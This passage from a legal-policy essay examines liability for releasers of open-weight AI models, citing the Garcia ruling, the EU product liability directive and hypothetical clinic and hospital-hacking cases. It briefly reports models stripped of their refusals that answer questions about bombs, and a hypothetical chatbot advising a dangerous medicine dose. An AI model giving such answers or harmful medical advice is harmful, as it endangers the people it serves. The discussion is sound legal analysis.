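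The Florida court also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting, partly because Google's services were tailored to Character Technologies. The court contrasted these with services offered to everyone on the same terms, which is how most releasers offer weights.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the decision and suggests that the novelty of the technology confused the judge. Other courts don't have to follow a trial court's early order, so the ruling is better evidence of which arguments can survive than of who will win. The other early suits that Ramakrishnan lists are also against companies, such as OpenAI, that run chatbots and keep the models on their own computers.

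### American laws that treat openness specially

American legislators have made some allowances for open software, but the clearest recent examples do not concern damages. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which requires operating systems to obtain users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Volunteer projects objected that they had no central accounts. Legislators then revised the bill to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence to "copy, redistribute, and modify" it, and Colorado took a similar approach.

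No American statute appears to give those who release open weights general immunity from injury claims. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have increased their responsibility for derivatives. MacCarthy opposes the apparent exclusion of open-weight models from the federal safety review, but that exclusion is no defence in a lawsuit. Hyperdimensional notes that most American bills to create general liability for software developers have failed. Developers are still subject to ordinary tort law, which applies without a new statute.

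### A clinic's chatbot gives harmful advice

Suppose a university publishes a model under an open licence, with no commercial partner. A company fine-tunes it on medical texts and sells a chatbot to a clinic in 2028. The chatbot tells a patient to double the dose of a heart medicine, and the patient ends up in hospital.

In the EU, the patient would claim against the company that made the chatbot. The company can't avoid liability by showing that the error came from the university's model. It might argue that medical advice is information and not a product, but the patient's complaint would be about the software that produced the advice. The patient could ask for the conversation logs and the company's test results. If the cause was still unclear, it could be enough to show that a defect was likely.

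The directive would not make the clinic pay just for using the chatbot, but the patient could sue the clinic for poor care under national law. If the clinic had fine-tuned the model and used it commercially, the clinic could be liable as the manufacturer. The patient could sue the university only for fault, and would probably lose if the university had tested the model sensibly and warned builders not to use it for medical advice without further work.

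In the United States, the patient would probably sue both the clinic and the company for negligence. A product claim would be harder than in *Garcia* because the injury came directly from what the chatbot told the patient. The patient's lawyers would therefore emphasise the chatbot's design, such as the company's failure to add a simple check against maximum doses. The case against the university would be weaker because it neither designed nor controlled the chatbot. That case would be stronger if the university had advertised the model for clinical use or helped the company adapt it.

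Dividing the blame could take years. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) looks for a principled way to apportion responsibility among doctors, health organisations and others by treating them as a common enterprise. The patient might then not need to prove whose mistake it was. But it would be hard to justify including a university whose only connection to the others was publishing a file they downloaded.

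A contract can determine who bears the final cost. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* observes that an agreement between the original developer and the modifier can shift the risk of liability. The company and the clinic can negotiate such an agreement, but the company's only agreement with the university is probably the licence.

### A criminal uses a stripped copy

Suppose a hobbyist removes a model's refusals and posts the copy online. A criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network, the systems shut down, and a patient suffers because treatment comes too late. The criminal is liable everywhere but may have no money, and the police may never find them.

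The EU directive wouldn't apply to the hobbyist or to a non-commercial university. Against a commercial releaser, the patient could argue that safeguards anyone can remove in an afternoon were defective from the start. The releaser would reply that the safeguards worked when it published the model, but the patient's argument is stronger because the weakness already existed then and specialists knew about it. Still, the public can hardly expect tamper-proof safeguards when no known method provides them. The directive also links reasonably foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which would not include an attack on a hospital.

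The patient might have a better claim against whoever made the hospital's software. Under the European Union's rules, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the example in the recitals is a criminal exploiting a security flaw. If the hospital's software was less secure than people were entitled to expect, its manufacturer could have to pay in full.

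In the United States, the releaser would argue that the criminal's act broke the chain of causation, but that defence doesn't always work. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida Supreme Court decision that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. More generally, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that crime. But he also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a pupil robs a cryptocurrency account, and thinks it implausible that the developer should pay simply for releasing it. Apertus would be closer to that programming teacher, while a model that could take over hospital networks by itself would be closer to the anthrax.

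*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer who blames a jailbreak would have to identify the user, prove the jailbreak and possibly show that its safeguards were adequate. A developer who releases open weights could rarely identify the user. But the victim has to show which model the criminal used, which is also very difficult without a hosted service's logs. Tse and colleagues add that users can remove any marks that label output as AI-generated.

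A developer can make itself harder to sue by choosing open release, the riskier option, which Ramakrishnan calls a perverse incentive. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a court can treat an unjustified open release as careless in itself.

Even if the victim identifies the model, the releaser can argue that the criminal would have used another one. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and if several models are equally capable, every releaser can make it. American courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug whose victims couldn't tell which company had made the doses that injured them. Courts let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. That solution would be hard to apply to open models, because nobody knows how often criminals use each one.

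### Control or foreseeability

Slater argues that a developer's obligations should reflect its "actual knowledge and control", and that the law shouldn't require developers to monitor everything other people do with their work. He wants each duty to fall on someone who can carry it out, without exempting open projects from regulation. His age-check example supports this, because a rule that volunteers can't follow doesn't protect children.

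In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, Harris (2023), the Berkeley researcher who later questioned Runway about Stable Diffusion, argues against any exemptions for open releases. He calls an open release an "irreversible imposition of risk upon society" and wants developers to pay for reasonably foreseeable misuse and hosting sites to bear some liability. One of his students took 15 minutes to install a version of Llama 2 stripped of its safety features on a laptop, and got compelling, if not fully coherent, answers to questions about bombs and mass killing.

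The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a releaser's control changes over time. The releaser controls everything before publication, when it can learn what an altered copy would do, but little beyond its own page afterwards. Slater's principle is therefore a good reason not to make a university police every copy, but it doesn't excuse the university for failing to test the model beforehand. The Florida court also required both foreseeable risk and control, and it found both in the app's release.

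Harris's proposal counts too many harms as foreseeable. He includes all the risks he discusses, from disinformation to surveillance, and almost any capable language model could contribute to some of them. He accepts that not every open model is a threat, but he would class a model as higher-risk if it had more than 10 billion parameters or cost more than $100,000 to train. The larger Apertus model has seven times that many parameters, and both sizes almost certainly cost more than $100,000 to train. A more workable duty would cover severe harms that the releaser could have discovered with reasonable testing and that its model made materially easier to cause.

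Good intentions don't remove that duty. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares the supposed immunity of open-source developers with charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits by people they had harmed. But openness can affect what counts as reasonable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that developers can always protect closed models better than open ones. If juries compared every open release with a closed service, they might find every open release careless. They should instead ask whether publishing the weights was reasonable given the model's dangers and benefits, and whether the releaser took the precautions available for open weights.

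### When the person at fault can't pay

Victims often sue whoever has money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that this will often be the developer of the underlying model, even if someone else was more to blame. A well-known university could be sued for the same reason, particularly after a small builder goes bankrupt.

Insurance could pay victims without ruining the defendant, but insurers need to estimate the risk. Suppose a university faces a one in 1,000 chance each year of a €5 million claim. The expected cost is €5,000 a year, but it would be €50,000 if the chance were one in 100. With no past judgments against releasers, an insurer can't easily tell which estimate is right, and may charge the higher price or refuse coverage. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, AI companies might find liability insurance impossible to get,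 and only the richest could cover their own losses. Before publishing a model, a research group should at least ask whether its university's policy covers published models.

A compensation fund could help when the responsible person is unknown or bankrupt. The EU directive lets member states use existing schemes for particular sectors or set up new ones when nobody can be held liable or the liable parties can't pay. Under the directive, the money should preferably come from outside the public budget, perhaps from a levy on companies that earn money from AI. A fund would suit the hospital patient, who did nothing wrong and may never learn which model the criminal used. But it would do little to make releasers more careful unless those who took greater risks paid more into it.

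### Safe harbours and chilled research

A safe harbour protects someone from liability if they meet set conditions. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) draws on the law of donated food and blood. Judges traditionally held donors to the same rules as sellers, and legislators later gave donors limited protection. American federal law, for instance, shields people who donate apparently wholesome food unless they were grossly negligent or meant to cause harm. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) proposes holding open models to the same standards as other models, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research.

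A sensible safe harbour for open weights would protect a non-commercial releaser that tested an altered copy for severe dangers, published its findings and warned builders about known weaknesses. It would not protect a releaser that ignored a bad result, or a company that used a university as a front. Some victims would lose a possible defendant, so legislators should pair the safe harbour with a compensation fund. EU law already gives researchers most of this protection against claims for injuries caused by defective products, but they could still face claims based on fault.

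The case for a safe harbour depends partly on how much liability discourages research. There is little direct evidence that it does, since there is no known judgment against a releaser, but uncertainty alone might make university lawyers cautious. The Volokh Conspiracy warns that juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible, and that the resulting costs may discourage smaller firms from innovating.

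Ramakrishnan warns more specifically that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate their own models' risks. Garcia's case against Google shows how this could happen. Google employees had studied the dangers of its chatbot technology, and the court accepted that such research could help show that Google knew Character Technologies' product was defective. A developer that never looked for problems would leave less evidence. A safe harbour conditional on testing would reverse that incentive, because the releaser would need the test results to claim its protection.
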